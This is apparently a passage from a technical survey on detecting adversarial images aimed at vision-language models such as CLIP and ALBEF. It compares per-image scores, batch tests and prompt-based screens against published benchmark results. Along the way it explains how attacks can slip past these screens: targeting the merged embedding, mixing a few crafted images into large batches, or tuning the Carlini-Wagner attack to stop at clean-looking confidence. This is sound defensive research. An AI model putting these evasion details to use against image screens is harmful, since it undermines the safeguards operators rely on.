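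Lee and colleagues' score avoids this problem by using one mean per class. It is unclear which version GeoDetect uses. The published formula has a single mean and needs no class labels, but Hasanebrahimi and colleagues leave Mahalanobis distance and KDE out of their image-text retrieval tests because those data have no labels, which would make sense only if they fitted the two scores class by class. A defender may not have the labels for clean images that the per-class version needs.

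Neighbourhood size also affects what the scores measure. For k-NN, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use the 10 nearest neighbours. For LID, they use the nearest 100 in a batch of 128 for CLIP, and the nearest 40 in a batch of 64 for ALBEF and TCL. These LID neighbourhoods include most of a random batch, so they are barely local, and LID in these tests describes how evenly distant the image is from clean images in general.

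### Results for attacks on the image embedding

All the tests use attacks that target the encoder, namely Co-Attack and variants of Sep-Attack, which change the image in ten steps within the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attacked every image in a test set, mixed the attacked images with the clean ones, calibrated on a random 80% of the mixture and tested on the remaining 20%.

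For CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, all four scores reached an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the AUROC ranged from 96.6% to 99.7%, depending on the score and the attack. These results were all better than those of MCM, a score based on class names.

The table shows AUROC on ImageNet, with FPR95 in brackets. The last column is for an attack on ALBEF's merged embedding.

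| Score | CLIP (ResNet-50), image embedding attacked | ALBEF, image embedding attacked | ALBEF, merged embedding attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 99.65% (1.62%) | 98.60% (7.23%) | 51.92% (93.61%) |
| LID | 99.31% (1.87%) | 91.85% (29.41%) | 78.77% (67.68%) |
| KDE | 98.72% (7.24%) | 96.78% (16.93%) | 66.83% (81.75%) |
| Mahalanobis | 96.62% (9.32%) | 99.94% (0.20%) | 81.41% (64.82%) |

The best score depends on the model. On CLIP, k-NN performs best and Mahalanobis distance worst. On ALBEF, Mahalanobis distance is nearly perfect and LID performs worst when the attack targets the image embedding. The differences in FPR95 are large, so a defender would have to find out which score suits a given encoder.

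The Mahalanobis figures may slightly overstate detection performance. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe computing the mean and covariance from the same clean dataset whose images they then attack and score. If so, the clean test images helped define what counts as normal but their adversarial copies did not, and new clean images would tend to score a little higher than the ones in the test.

The perfect results on CIFAR also call for caution. CIFAR pictures measure only 32 × 32 pixels, so the model's input is a much enlarged picture with no fine detail. An attack on the enlarged picture adds detail that no clean image has, which probably makes the crafted copies easy to spot. The number of classes is a less likely explanation. In the attack on ALBEF's merged embedding, k-NN reached 99.2% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but only 76.0% on STL-10, which has ten classes and larger pictures.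 ImageNet is a better guide to how the screen would perform on ordinary photographs.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested image-text retrieval, in which a model finds the caption for an image or the image for a caption. They used MS-COCO and Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. On CLIP, k-NN had an AUROC of at least 99.5% in every test. LID had an AUROC of at least 96.5%, but its false alarm rate varied more. On Flickr30k with Co-Attack, LID had an AUROC of 96.55% and an FPR95 of 25.63% for CLIP with a vision transformer, a different type of image encoder. k-NN had an FPR95 of 0.50% in the same test.

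### Attacks on the merged embedding

The scores are much weaker when the attack targets the merged embedding of a fused model. On ALBEF with ImageNet pictures, k-NN drops from 98.6% to 51.9%, which is close to guessing. On TCL with Flickr30k it drops from 96.1% to 32.9%.

A figure of 32.9% means that in about two-thirds of the pairs, the crafted image was closer to its clean neighbours than the clean image was to its own. The image embedding is only an intermediate result for this attack. The attacker needs the image to change the multimodal encoder's output, which doesn't require moving the image embedding away from clean ones. The embedding can even move into a more crowded region.

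The image embedding still carries a trace of the attack. Mahalanobis distance, which uses the same embedding as k-NN, reaches 81.4% on ALBEF with ImageNet and more than 99% on the four other classification datasets. This is likely because the attack moves the embedding a short way in directions where clean images vary little. That movement adds little to the ordinary distance.

LID also does better than k-NN, with 78.8% on ALBEF with ImageNet and 84.7% on TCL with Flickr30k. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the extra LID value computed on the merged embedding, which the attack targets. This is plausible, but LID also has the advantage that its logistic regression can learn to treat a low value at some layer as suspicious, whereas the k-NN rule always treats a large distance as the warning sign. Reversing the k-NN rule for TCL would have given it an AUROC of 67.1% on Flickr30k.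 Measuring how much LID itself contributes would require computing k-NN at the same layers and combining the values in the same way.

Even the better-performing scores would be hard to use for screening. LID has an FPR95 of 56% for TCL on Flickr30k, and the lowest FPR95 of any score for ALBEF on ImageNet is 65%.

Co-Attack targets image and text together but does not cause the same collapse. On ALBEF with ImageNet, k-NN detects it with an AUROC of 98.6%, the same as for the attack on the image embedding. Good detection results on an attack that alters both inputs therefore do not show that a fused model's merged embedding is safe.

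### Calibration and unseen attacks

GeoDetect's main tests use the same attack, with the same budget and against the same model, to craft images for both calibration and testing. This overlap affects the four scores differently.

The formulas for k-NN, KDE and Mahalanobis distance use nothing learned from crafted images, and calibrating a threshold does not change the scores' AUROC. The AUROC figures are therefore fair evidence about an attack the defender has not prepared for, provided the defender did not use that attack to choose the score or its settings. But a threshold chosen for one attack may let through most images from a weaker attack that moves embeddings half as far.

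For LID, the crafted images also determine the weight of each layer. Its AUROC therefore measures how well the screen detects an attack it was calibrated on. The AUROC could be lower for an attack that leaves traces in other layers, and measuring the difference would require calibrating on some attacks and evaluating on others.

Work on classifiers gives some evidence that a detector tuned on one attack can detect others. Lee and colleagues tuned their detector on FGSM alone and could still detect BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Ma and colleagues found that LID values from a simple attack could help to detect more complex ones. Both detectors, however, used the features of the network under attack.

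Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report that GeoDetect remains robust against SGA, an improved version of Co-Attack, and under changes to the neighbourhood size, batch size, layers and number of available samples. These checks only use attacks that target the encoder. The main tests use a single perturbation budget and do not include Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool or warps. The attacker in these tests also ignores the screen. In retrieval tests where the attacker takes the score into account, the AUROC of k-NN on CLIP drops to 60–75%.

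GeoDetect's calibration set also lacks the noisy images that Ma and colleagues used. A threshold chosen only to separate clean images from adversarial ones may reject a grainy photograph from a cheap camera.

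## Testing a batch of images for cluster separation

The distance and density scores in the previous section are computed for one image at a time. An operator who has a group of images can instead use a two-sample test to check whether the group looks like a random sample from the same distribution as the clean reference set. Random differences between images average out over a group, so the test can detect a shift too small to recognise in a single image, but its result applies only to the group as a whole.

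A batch might be the last 50 uploads to a website from one account, or a dataset from an outside supplier that a company checks before training on it. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian et al., 2026) describes a monitor that keeps a queue of recent images and tests them whenever enough have accumulated. After an alarm, the operator can slow down the source, switch on a detector that uses more compute, or ask a person to look.

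### Distance between centres and silhouette

The simplest measure compares the average embedding of the reference set, m_X, with the average embedding of the batch, m_Y:

separation = ‖m_X − m_Y‖ / s

Here s is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an image from the centre of its own group. Even two clean groups have slightly different centres by chance, with a separation of about √(1/n + 1/m) for n reference images and m images in the batch. That is 0.17 for groups of 100 and 50, but only 0.014 for two groups of 10,000, so a separation of 0.17 is expected by chance in the small test but is strong evidence of a real difference in the large one.

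The silhouette compares distances between individual images. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own group and b its average distance to the images in the other group. Its silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the score for the two groups is the average over all images. A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

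Both measures can be low even when two clusters are easy to separate. Suppose two round clouds in 512 dimensions each have a typical radius of 7.6, roughly that of CLIP's images, and their centres are 2 apart. The separation is 0.26 and the silhouette is about 0.02. But along the line through the centres, each cloud has a standard deviation of 7.6 / √512 ≈ 0.34. The centres are therefore about six standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them would sort almost every image correctly. CLIP's clouds are not round, so how well a threshold works on real images depends on how much clean images vary in the direction of the attack.

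### The maximum mean discrepancy test

A batch can have the same centre as the clean images but a different spread, and a comparison of centres would miss this. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect any difference between two distributions, given enough images:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random clean images, y and y′ are random images from the source of the batch, and E is the average. The kernel k measures how similar two images are. If the average similarity is 0.60 among clean images, 0.58 within the batch and 0.55 between clean images and batch images, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.08.

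If k is the dot product, MMD² is the squared distance between the centres. Most tests use a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), for which MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The choice of features for the kernel matters greatly. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* that clean and adversarial images differed most in the last layers of a classifier. Their test, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), therefore uses features from those layers, and later work treats it as the baseline to improve on.

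The operator still needs a threshold, and a permutation test supplies one without any crafted images. The test pools the reference images and the batch, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes MMD². Repeating this many times gives the range of values that chance alone produces. With 99 random splits and a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, the test flags the batch if no more than four of the recomputed values are at least as large as the original value.

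Suppose four clean images score 1, 2, 3 and 4, four incoming images score 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the statistic is the difference between the two averages. There are 70 ways to split the eight scores into two groups of four. Only two of them give a difference as large as the observed one, a probability of 2.9%, so the test flags the batch at the 5% level. With three images on each side, the lowest possible probability is 2 in 20, or 10%, so the test could not flag any batch at that level.

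The false alarm rate stays at 5% or below only if clean batches are random samples from the reference distribution, and uploads from one account rarely are. If the owner photographs only beagles, a sensitive test will correctly find that the batch differs from the reference set, even though nobody has tampered with the images.

### Batches with few crafted images

An attacker can mix a few crafted images into many clean ones. If a share p of the batch is adversarial, the batch's expected centre moves p times as far as it would if every image were adversarial. MMD² is a squared distance, so it falls to p² times its full value. With 5% of the images attacked, MMD² keeps 0.05² = 0.25% of its full value, while the random variation between batches stays about the same.

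Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images, using PGD with a budget of 4/255 against a ResNet-18 classifier. The table shows the share of batches that each test flagged. This share is the test power when the batches contain adversarial images and the false alarm rate when they do not. The second column is calculated from the formula.

| Attacked share | MMD² as a share of the full signal | SAMMD | Variance discrepancy | USAD |
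|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 82.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% | 62.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 36% | 34.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 16% | 19.6% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 4% | 5.2% | 77.8% | 35.0% |
| 0% | 0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

With ten crafted images among the 50, SAMMD flagged the batch about as often as it flagged clean batches. Variance discrepancy, which compares how widely the features of the two groups spread, did far better. Zhou and colleagues argue that attacks often change this spread more than they change the average. USAD combines variance discrepancy with a measure of how the features respond to random noise, but in this test it performed worse than variance discrepancy alone. All these results use features from the attacked classifier, and CLIP embeddings might behave differently.

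Larger batches help less when a smaller share of the images is crafted. At a perturbation budget of 8/255 and with 100 reference images, the power of USAD for batches with 10% crafted images rose from 65.0% to 96.1% as the batch grew from 50 images to 1,000. With 5% crafted images, it rose from 15.0% to only 39.6%, and with 2% it never exceeded about 11%. The power of SAMMD stayed near its false alarm rate even with 10% crafted images.

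The size of the reference set causes part of this limit. The test's precision depends on an effective sample size of nm / (n + m), where n and m are the numbers of reference and batch images. This value cannot exceed the smaller of the two numbers. With 100 reference images, enlarging the batch from 50 to 1,000 raises the effective sample size from 33 to 91. Zhou and colleagues calculate that detecting an attack on half as large a share of the batch requires about four times the effective sample size. By this rule, a test that works with 50 reference images and a batch of 50 attacked images would need about 20,000 of each if only 5% of the batch were attacked.

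Zhou and colleagues also checked whether harmless differences trigger the test, using CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean images. Variance discrepancy flagged 9.8% of these batches, above the nominal false alarm rate of 5%. When they raised the threshold so that the test flagged only 1% of them, it still caught 99.9% of fully attacked PGD batches. Setting this threshold requires examples of the harmless change, and raising it makes diluted attacks harder to detect.

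### Topological signatures in CLIP and BLIP

Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues applied batch tests to joint image-text embeddings in *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments*. They attacked the zero-shot classifiers of five CLIP models and three versions of BLIP, a similar model from Salesforce, so the attacks targeted the encoder. They used images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and their attacks included FGSM, BIM, PGD, AutoAttack and Carlini-Wagner.

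The method uses persistent homology, which describes the shape of a set of points at every scale. It starts with separate points and links every pair no further apart than a distance ε. As ε grows, clusters merge, and loops appear and later fill in. Each feature appears at a value of ε called its birth, b, and disappears at a value called its death, d. Its persistence is d − b.

Suppose three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3. The first two merge at ε = 1, and the third joins them at ε = 2. The persistences are 1 and 2, excluding the cluster that never disappears. Their total, 3, is also the length of the shortest network that connects all the points, so it grows when points scatter.

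Vu and colleagues define two topological-contrastive losses that compare the cloud of image embeddings with the cloud of class-name embeddings. The total persistence (TP) loss is

TP = Σᵢ |Persᵢ(images) − Persᵢ(texts)|, where Persᵢ = Σ (d − b)^α

The index i stands for the type of feature (0 for clusters, 1 for loops), and the exponent α sets how much long-lived features count. The multi-scale kernel (MK) loss compares each image feature p = (b, d) with each text feature q:

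MK = 1/(8πσ) Σ [exp(−‖p − q‖² / 8σ) − exp(−‖p − q̄‖² / 8σ)]

Here q̄ is q with birth and death swapped, σ sets the scale, and the sum also runs over the types of feature. The second term cancels the first for features that vanish as soon as they appear. Despite its name, the MK loss is a kind of similarity. It increases when the features of the two clouds match, and also when the clouds have more features.

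Vu and colleagues tested how the losses respond by gradually replacing clean images with adversarial copies that had changed the model's answer. At a budget of 4/255, the TP loss rose steadily in 58 of the 65 listed combinations of model, dataset and attack, and six of the seven exceptions involve FGSM or BIM. The MK loss mostly rose for CLIP on CIFAR-10 and for BLIP on ImageNet, but fell in every test of CLIP on ImageNet. An operator therefore needs to check the model and the data before treating a high MK loss as a warning sign.

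The paper attributes the rise in total persistence (TP) to scattering. An attack moves an image just far enough to change its top class, but not to where real images of that class lie. In simulations, looser clusters did give a higher TP. For FGSM, the paper suggests that the crafted images form new clusters, so TP peaks when clean and crafted images are mixed and then falls again.

The TP loss probably depends little on the text. The class names stay fixed while the images change, so if the images' total persistence is larger than the texts', the text term only subtracts a constant. This is very likely with thousands of images and ten class names, as for CIFAR-10. In that case, the rise in TP shows that the image cloud has scattered, which a defender could measure without a text encoder. In a separate experiment, Vu and colleagues also altered the texts, using prompts such as one describing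 an apple that resembles an aquarium fish. Both losses again changed steadily as the share of altered texts grew.

#### Adding the losses to an MMD test

A steady trend over thousands of images is not yet a test for a batch of 50. Vu and colleagues therefore compute the gradient of the loss for each image, which shows how moving that image's embedding would change the loss. They do this after adding the batch to a large held-out set of clean images, 1,000 for CIFAR and 3,000 for ImageNet. The new kernel is

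k = [(1 − ε₀) τ + ε₀] ν

where ν is the similarity of two embeddings, τ is the similarity of their gradients and ε₀ is a constant between 0 and 1. Two images get a high value only if they lie close together and affect the shape of the cloud in a similar way. Computing the gradients for a whole batch at once makes them depend on each other, which breaks an assumption of the test, but the measured false alarm rates stayed at about 5% or lower.

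The power tests used batches of 50 images for CIFAR and 100 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 with CLIP, SAMMD and its topological versions detected almost 100% of batches for many attacks, even at small budgets. The TP version's gains over SAMMD were larger on ImageNet. The table shows the reported gains for PGD.

| Model | Gain at a budget of 1/255 | Gain at a budget of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 3.6% | 14.3% |
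| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| BLIP ViT-B/14 | 1.5% | 0% |
| BLIP ViT-B/129 | 16.7% | 0% |

The gains for BLIP are zero because both tests already had 100% power. Each test ran over 100 trials, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points when power is near 50%, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. With batches of 500 images, the advantage disappears because SAMMD also reaches 100%. The adversarial batches in all these tests contained only crafted images, so the results do not measure how well the TP version would work on an upload in which 5% of the images are crafted.

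### From a batch to a single image

A batch test can detect an attack almost every time, even when the same score classifies single images little better than guessing. Suppose the score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises its average by 0.5. For a single image, the AUROC is about 64%, and catching 95% of the crafted images means flagging 87% of the clean ones. The average score of 100 crafted images has a standard error of only 0.1, so the shift is five standard errors and a batch test would almost never miss it.

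Researchers often illustrate a detector with a two-dimensional plot in which clean and adversarial images form separate clusters. Popular plotting methods such as t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep close neighbours together, and they can exaggerate or invent gaps between groups. A plot that uses the labels to choose its directions is even less reliable. In 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 200 images perfectly by label, even if the labels are random. The clusters may also reflect an accidental difference in how the images were prepared, such as saving only the clean ones as JPEGs. To show that a screen can judge single images, a researcher has to fix the score and threshold before measuring the errors on new images.

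For the same reason, a significant batch test does not identify which images to reject. If 5 of 100 uploaded images are adversarial, rejecting the whole batch discards 95 clean ones. The operator can run a single-image detector on the flagged batch, but that detector has its own errors. Zhou and colleagues show how to split their statistic into a contribution from each image, so the operator can inspect the images in order of contribution, but the guaranteed false alarm rate still applies only to the batch. An image's contribution also depends on the rest of the batch, so the same photograph can rank high in one batch and low in another.

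## Scores based on class names

CLIP can compare images with text, so a defender can score a single image by how well it matches the class names. The defender needs clean images only to set the threshold, not to compute the score. Researchers designed these scores to detect unfamiliar subjects, such as a staircase sent to a dog-breed classifier, and others have since tried them on adversarial images.

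### Maximum softmax probability and maximum concept matching

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that a classifier gives to its top class. A low MSP suggests an unfamiliar subject, because the classifier has found no class that clearly fits.

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, adapted this idea to CLIP and called the result maximum concept matching (MCM). If sₖ is the cosine similarity between the image and the prompt for class k, then

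MCM = max over k of exp(sₖ / t) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / t)

This is the top zero-shot probability from CLIP's usual formula, but with the temperature t set to 1 instead of roughly 0.01.

Suppose there are three classes, and a photograph of a beagle has similarities of 0.28 to "beagle", 0.22 to "corgi" and 0.20 to "poodle". Its MCM score is 0.349. A photograph of a staircase, with similarities of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.20 to the same names, scores 0.336. An image that matched all three names equally would score 0.333. The scores are close together, but a threshold of 0.345 separates the beagle from the staircase.

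At a temperature of 1, the differences between similarities are small compared with t, and the formula is close to

MCM ≈ (1 / K) × (1 + (s_max − s̄) / t)

where K is the number of classes, s_max the highest similarity and s̄ the average. The score therefore measures how far the best match stands above the average match. Raising t further shrinks all the scores but hardly changes their order, which explains why Ming and colleagues got similar results with t = 1 and t = 10. At t = 0.01, the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the best match and its closest rivals.

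Using the highest similarity alone works much less well than MCM. CLIP gives some images moderately high similarities to every text, so an unfamiliar subject can have as high a maximum as a familiar one. Subtracting the average similarity removes most of this effect. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Ming and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 83.59% for the highest similarity and 90.77% for MCM.

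They also prove that the softmax formula does at least as well as the highest similarity if t is above a certain bound, which they estimate at 0.65 for a test with 100 classes. That estimate is very sensitive to the detection threshold. They use a threshold of about 0.011, but 0.0105 would raise the bound to about 1.25, above the temperature they use. The measured improvement is better evidence for the softmax formula than this estimate.

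### Negative labels

MCM uses only the names of the known classes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, added thousands of other words, called negative labels, that an unfamiliar image might match better. Their score, NegLabel, is the share of the total match that goes to the known classes:

NegLabel = A / (A + B)

A = Σₖ exp(sₖ / t), summed over the class names

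B = Σⱼ exp(nⱼ / t), summed over the negative labels

Here nⱼ is the image's similarity to negative label j. Suppose the negative labels are "staircase" and "teapot", and the photograph of a staircase has similarities of 0.27 and 0.18 to them. With t = 0.01, its NegLabel score is about 0.004. If the beagle image has similarities of 0.18 and 0.16 to the same labels, its score is above 0.999.

NegLabel needs the low temperature because at t = 1, every word would contribute almost equally to the sums, and one strong match among thousands of weak ones would barely change them.

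Jiang and colleagues take the negative labels from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large dictionary database. For each word, they find the similarity that only 5% of the class names exceed, and they keep the 10,000 words with the lowest values. Ignoring the closest 5% prevents a few odd class names from ruling out a useful word. They then split the words into 100 groups and average the groups' scores, which limits the effect on the score when a known image happens to match a negative label.

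A simple model explains why a long list of negative labels helps. Suppose a familiar image matches each negative label with a probability of 1%, and an unfamiliar image with a probability of 2%. With 100 labels, the expected numbers of matches are 1 and 2, and chance easily hides the difference. With 10,000 labels, they are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so the two kinds of image hardly overlap.

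The model assumes that matches are independent and that later labels are as useful as earlier ones, which stops being true as the list grows. In tests, AUROC rose from 91.60% with 1,000 labels to 94.21% with 10,000, then fell to 92.70% with 50,000.

### Results on unfamiliar subjects

The standard test uses ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known subjects. The unfamiliar images come from four other collections: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes) and Textures. None of their classes overlap with ImageNet's.

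FPR95 has a different meaning in this test. The tester sets the threshold to pass 95% of the familiar images, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. A high value therefore means many missed detections, not many false alarms.

Three recent methods try to improve on NegLabel:

- Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *OT-DETECTOR*, treat a set of test images and the class names as two piles of equal mass and find the cheapest way to move one onto the other. An image is suspicious if little of its mass goes to any single class or if moving it costs a lot. They also crop each image repeatedly and keep the crops that match the predicted class most clearly.
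- Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, correct for words that are too close in meaning to the known classes. They treat the word list as a mixture of negative labels and such related words, estimate the contribution of the related words from slightly altered embeddings of the class names, and subtract it.
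- Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, update the comparison while the detector is running. Their method, CoEvo, adds negative labels in response to incoming images and stores the embeddings of images that it classifies confidently as familiar or unfamiliar.

The table shows averages over the four collections for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. None of these methods trains the model on ImageNet.

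| Score | AUROC | FPR95 (unfamiliar images that pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 83.59% | 69.08% |
| MCM | 90.77% | 42.74% |
| NegLabel | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| OT-Detector | 94.49% | 23.65% |
| Debiased negative labels | 94.52% | 22.37% |

Tang and colleagues report that CoEvo improves AUROC by 1.33% and reduces FPR95 by 45.98% compared with the best negative-label method. The FPR95 reduction must be relative, since NegLabel's FPR95 is only 25.40%. If their baseline was at least as good as NegLabel, CoEvo lets through at most about 14% of unfamiliar images.

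The choice of word list can matter more than these refinements. When Peng and colleagues replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, NegLabel's average AUROC fell to 89.29%, below MCM's. NegLabel's FPR95 on iNaturalist rose from 1.91% to 65.43%, probably because WordNet contains many species names that a list of common words leaves out.

MCM also makes more errors when the known classes cover a wider range of subjects. Its FPR95 rises from 0.33% with ten ImageNet classes to 32.58% with 100, because a longer list is more likely to contain a name that partly fits an unfamiliar image. But its FPR95 is only 7.09% with 200 bird species, whose names have little in common with most other subjects.

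Two of the newer methods would be awkward for screening adversarial images. OT-Detector scores each image as part of a set and assigns every class an equal share of the mass, so an image's score depends on the other images in the set. CoEvo stores images that it confidently classifies as familiar, so it could store an adversarial image as an example of a known class if the image matches that class strongly enough.

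### Why a crafted image can pass

An unfamiliar subject matches none of the class names well, but an attack can create a strong match to the wrong one. Suppose an attacker changes the beagle photograph so that its similarity to "corgi" rises to 0.30, while its similarities to "beagle" and "poodle" fall to 0.21 and 0.19. This raises its MCM score from 0.349 to 0.356, so any threshold that accepts the original also accepts the altered copy.

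The table compares this image with one from an attack that stops as soon as "corgi" becomes the top class.

| Image | Beagle | Corgi | Poodle | Score at t = 1 | Score at t = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean beagle | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.349 | 0.997 |
| Staircase | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.336 | 0.576 |
| Beagle, confident attack | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.356 | above 0.999 |
| Beagle, attack stops at the boundary | 0.255 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.341 | 0.622 |

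A threshold of 0.345 at t = 1 would catch the second attack, which behaves like DeepFool, because the classification of an image near the boundary between two classes is uncertain. PGD usually keeps altering the image after the predicted class has changed, because its loss continues to grow as the correct class becomes less likely. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting for how far the wrong class must lead.

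Negative labels do not solve the problem. NegLabel works because an unfamiliar image is more likely than a familiar one to match words outside the class list. There is no obvious reason for an image of a beagle to match more of those words after an attack makes the model classify it as a corgi. If its similarities to those words stay the same, the stronger match to "corgi" raises the NegLabel score. An attack could still disturb the embedding enough to produce extra matches, but Jiang and colleagues developed and tested the score for unfamiliar subjects, so their results do not show whether this happens.

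A score can be good at one task and poor at the other. For unfamiliar subjects, Ming and colleagues measured an AUROC of 73.14% for Mahalanobis distance on CLIP's image features and 90.77% for MCM. In GeoDetect's tests on adversarial ImageNet pictures, Mahalanobis distance did better, with 96.62% against MCM's 86.10%. The two studies used different CLIP encoders, but that is unlikely to explain the reversal.

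### MCM on attacks against the embedding

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used MCM as the baseline for GeoDetect. The table shows MCM's AUROC for attacks on the image embedding of CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, and on the image and merged embeddings of ALBEF.

| Dataset | Classes | CLIP, image embedding | ALBEF, image embedding | ALBEF, merged embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 65.47% | 91.20% | 47.43% |
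| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 41.13% | 82.80% | 33.55% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 95.82% | 96.83% | 65.32% |
| Food-101 | 101 | 91.70% | 90.26% | 41.98% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 86.10% | 92.15% | 63.03% |

These attacks do not target another class name, so the image often loses its match to the correct name without gaining an equally strong match to another, and the MCM score falls. This probably explains the good results on STL-10 and Food-101. Attacks that target a confident wrong classification would be a harder test.

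A likely cause of the spread in AUROC is how clearly CLIP recognises the clean images. Many clean images in the low-resolution CIFAR sets probably have low MCM scores already, so an attack cannot lower them much further. The number of classes does not explain the spread. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both have ten classes, but CLIP's AUROC differs by 30 percentage points between them. It differs by 50 points between CIFAR-100 and Food-101, which have almost the same number of classes.

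The AUROC of 41.13% on CIFAR-100 means adversarial images tended to match some class name more clearly than clean images did. The same happened on three datasets when the attack targeted ALBEF's merged embedding, where the image embedding is only an intermediate step in computing the target.

Even the better results are weak for a practical screen. On ImageNet, MCM has an FPR95 of 60.35% for the attack on CLIP's image embedding, compared with 1.62% for the nearest-neighbour distance.

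### MSP on attacks against the class scores

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested MSP on their attacks against CLIP's zero-shot classifier. The table shows AUROC for a ViT-B/16 encoder.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.95% | 67.43% | 99.42% |
| MI-FGSM | 92.59% | 69.69% | 99.88% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70.39% | 62.62% | 99.98% |
| Flow | 94.04% | 74.82% | 99.45% |
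| AutoAttack | 94.37% | 88.20% | 99.96% |

The lowest result across all three encoders is 58.27%, for Carlini-Wagner on STL-10 with ViT-B/32.

The order of the datasets is surprising. STL-10 was the easiest for MCM in the GeoDetect tests, but it is the hardest here. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and small pictures, so CLIP should often be unsure about clean images, yet MSP detects the attacks almost perfectly.

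The results make sense if a high MSP counted as suspicious. Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not say which direction they used, but the settings of their Carlini-Wagner attack suggest it was this one. The attack is set to raise the wrong class's softmax input at least 10 above that of every other class. If the softmax temperature is 1, an image that meets this target has an MSP of at least 99.1% with 200 classes. Few clean Tiny-ImageNet pictures are likely to reach that level, so an unusually high MSP would reveal the attack. Treating a low MSP as suspicious could hardly give an AUROC of 99.98%, because almost every clean picture would need an even higher MSP.

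With ten classes, the same attack gives an MSP of at least 99.96%. CLIP may be about as confident in many clean STL-10 images, which are larger and clearer, so the clean and adversarial scores overlap and the AUROC falls towards 50%. The number of classes therefore matters mainly because it affects how confident CLIP is in clean images. Unlike Carlini-Wagner, PGD and AutoAttack do not stop at a fixed lead, which could explain why MSP detects them better on STL-10. The attacks on STL-10 also had a smaller perturbation budget, which may have limited how confident CLIP became in the wrong answers.

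The paper's own response-profile detector beats MSP in every combination of attack and encoder on STL-10, but MSP does better in 6 of the 15 combinations on Tiny-ImageNet. Most of those 6 differences are small, but for Carlini-Wagner with ViT-B/32, MSP reaches 99.50% and the detector 91.68%. The detector uses general prompts instead of the class names, so it does not receive the classifier's confidence, and MSP can do better when confidence alone separates the images.

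The encoder can matter as much as the attack. For Flow on Tiny-ImageNet, MSP has an AUROC of 99.45% with ViT-B/16 but only 68.05% with ConvNeXt, another type of image encoder.

A defender who uses MSP or MCM also has to decide whether to flag low scores, high scores or both. Flagging low scores helps catch images of unfamiliar subjects and attacks that stop near a decision boundary, while flagging high scores helps catch attacks that continue to extreme confidence. Even if a screen flags both, an attacker could set the Carlini-Wagner attack to stop at a confidence typical of clean images.

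## Prompts that describe damage or general content

A screen can also compare an image with prompts that do not mention the classes. Krakover and colleagues use prompts that describe image damage, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". Vashagh and Razavi-Far use prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other broad subjects, and train a small network to recognise how an attack changes the similarities between the image and the prompts. Other researchers use training to choose the prompts or adjust the image embeddings.

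These designs differ mainly in how much they learn from crafted images. Training on an attack usually makes that attack easier to detect, but detecting it well is then weaker evidence that the detector will catch attacks the defender has never seen.

### Ten prompts about damage

Krakover and colleagues' screen, A4D (Attack- and Architecture-Agnostic Adversarial Detector), builds on their finding that many attacks shift CLIP embeddings in a similar direction. If that direction corresponds to something CLIP learned from captions, such as noise, an attack should make an image's embedding more similar to that of text about noise.

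Some of the ten prompts describe a visible defect, such as "An image with strange visual artifacts". Others describe a cause, such as "An image that contains tampering" or "An image with adversarial perturbations".

The screen works in four steps:

1. The defender computes the cosine similarity of 200 clean images to each of the ten prompts.
2. For each prompt, the defender subtracts the average similarity and divides by the standard deviation. This matters because CLIP may rate one prompt as more similar than another to almost every image.
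3. PCA on these standardised similarities finds the combination of prompts that varies most among clean images. This first principal component gives one weight vⱼ for each prompt j.
4. The defender standardises the similarities sⱼ of an incoming image with the same averages mⱼ and deviations dⱼ, and adds them up using the weights:

score = Σⱼ vⱼ (sⱼ − mⱼ) / dⱼ

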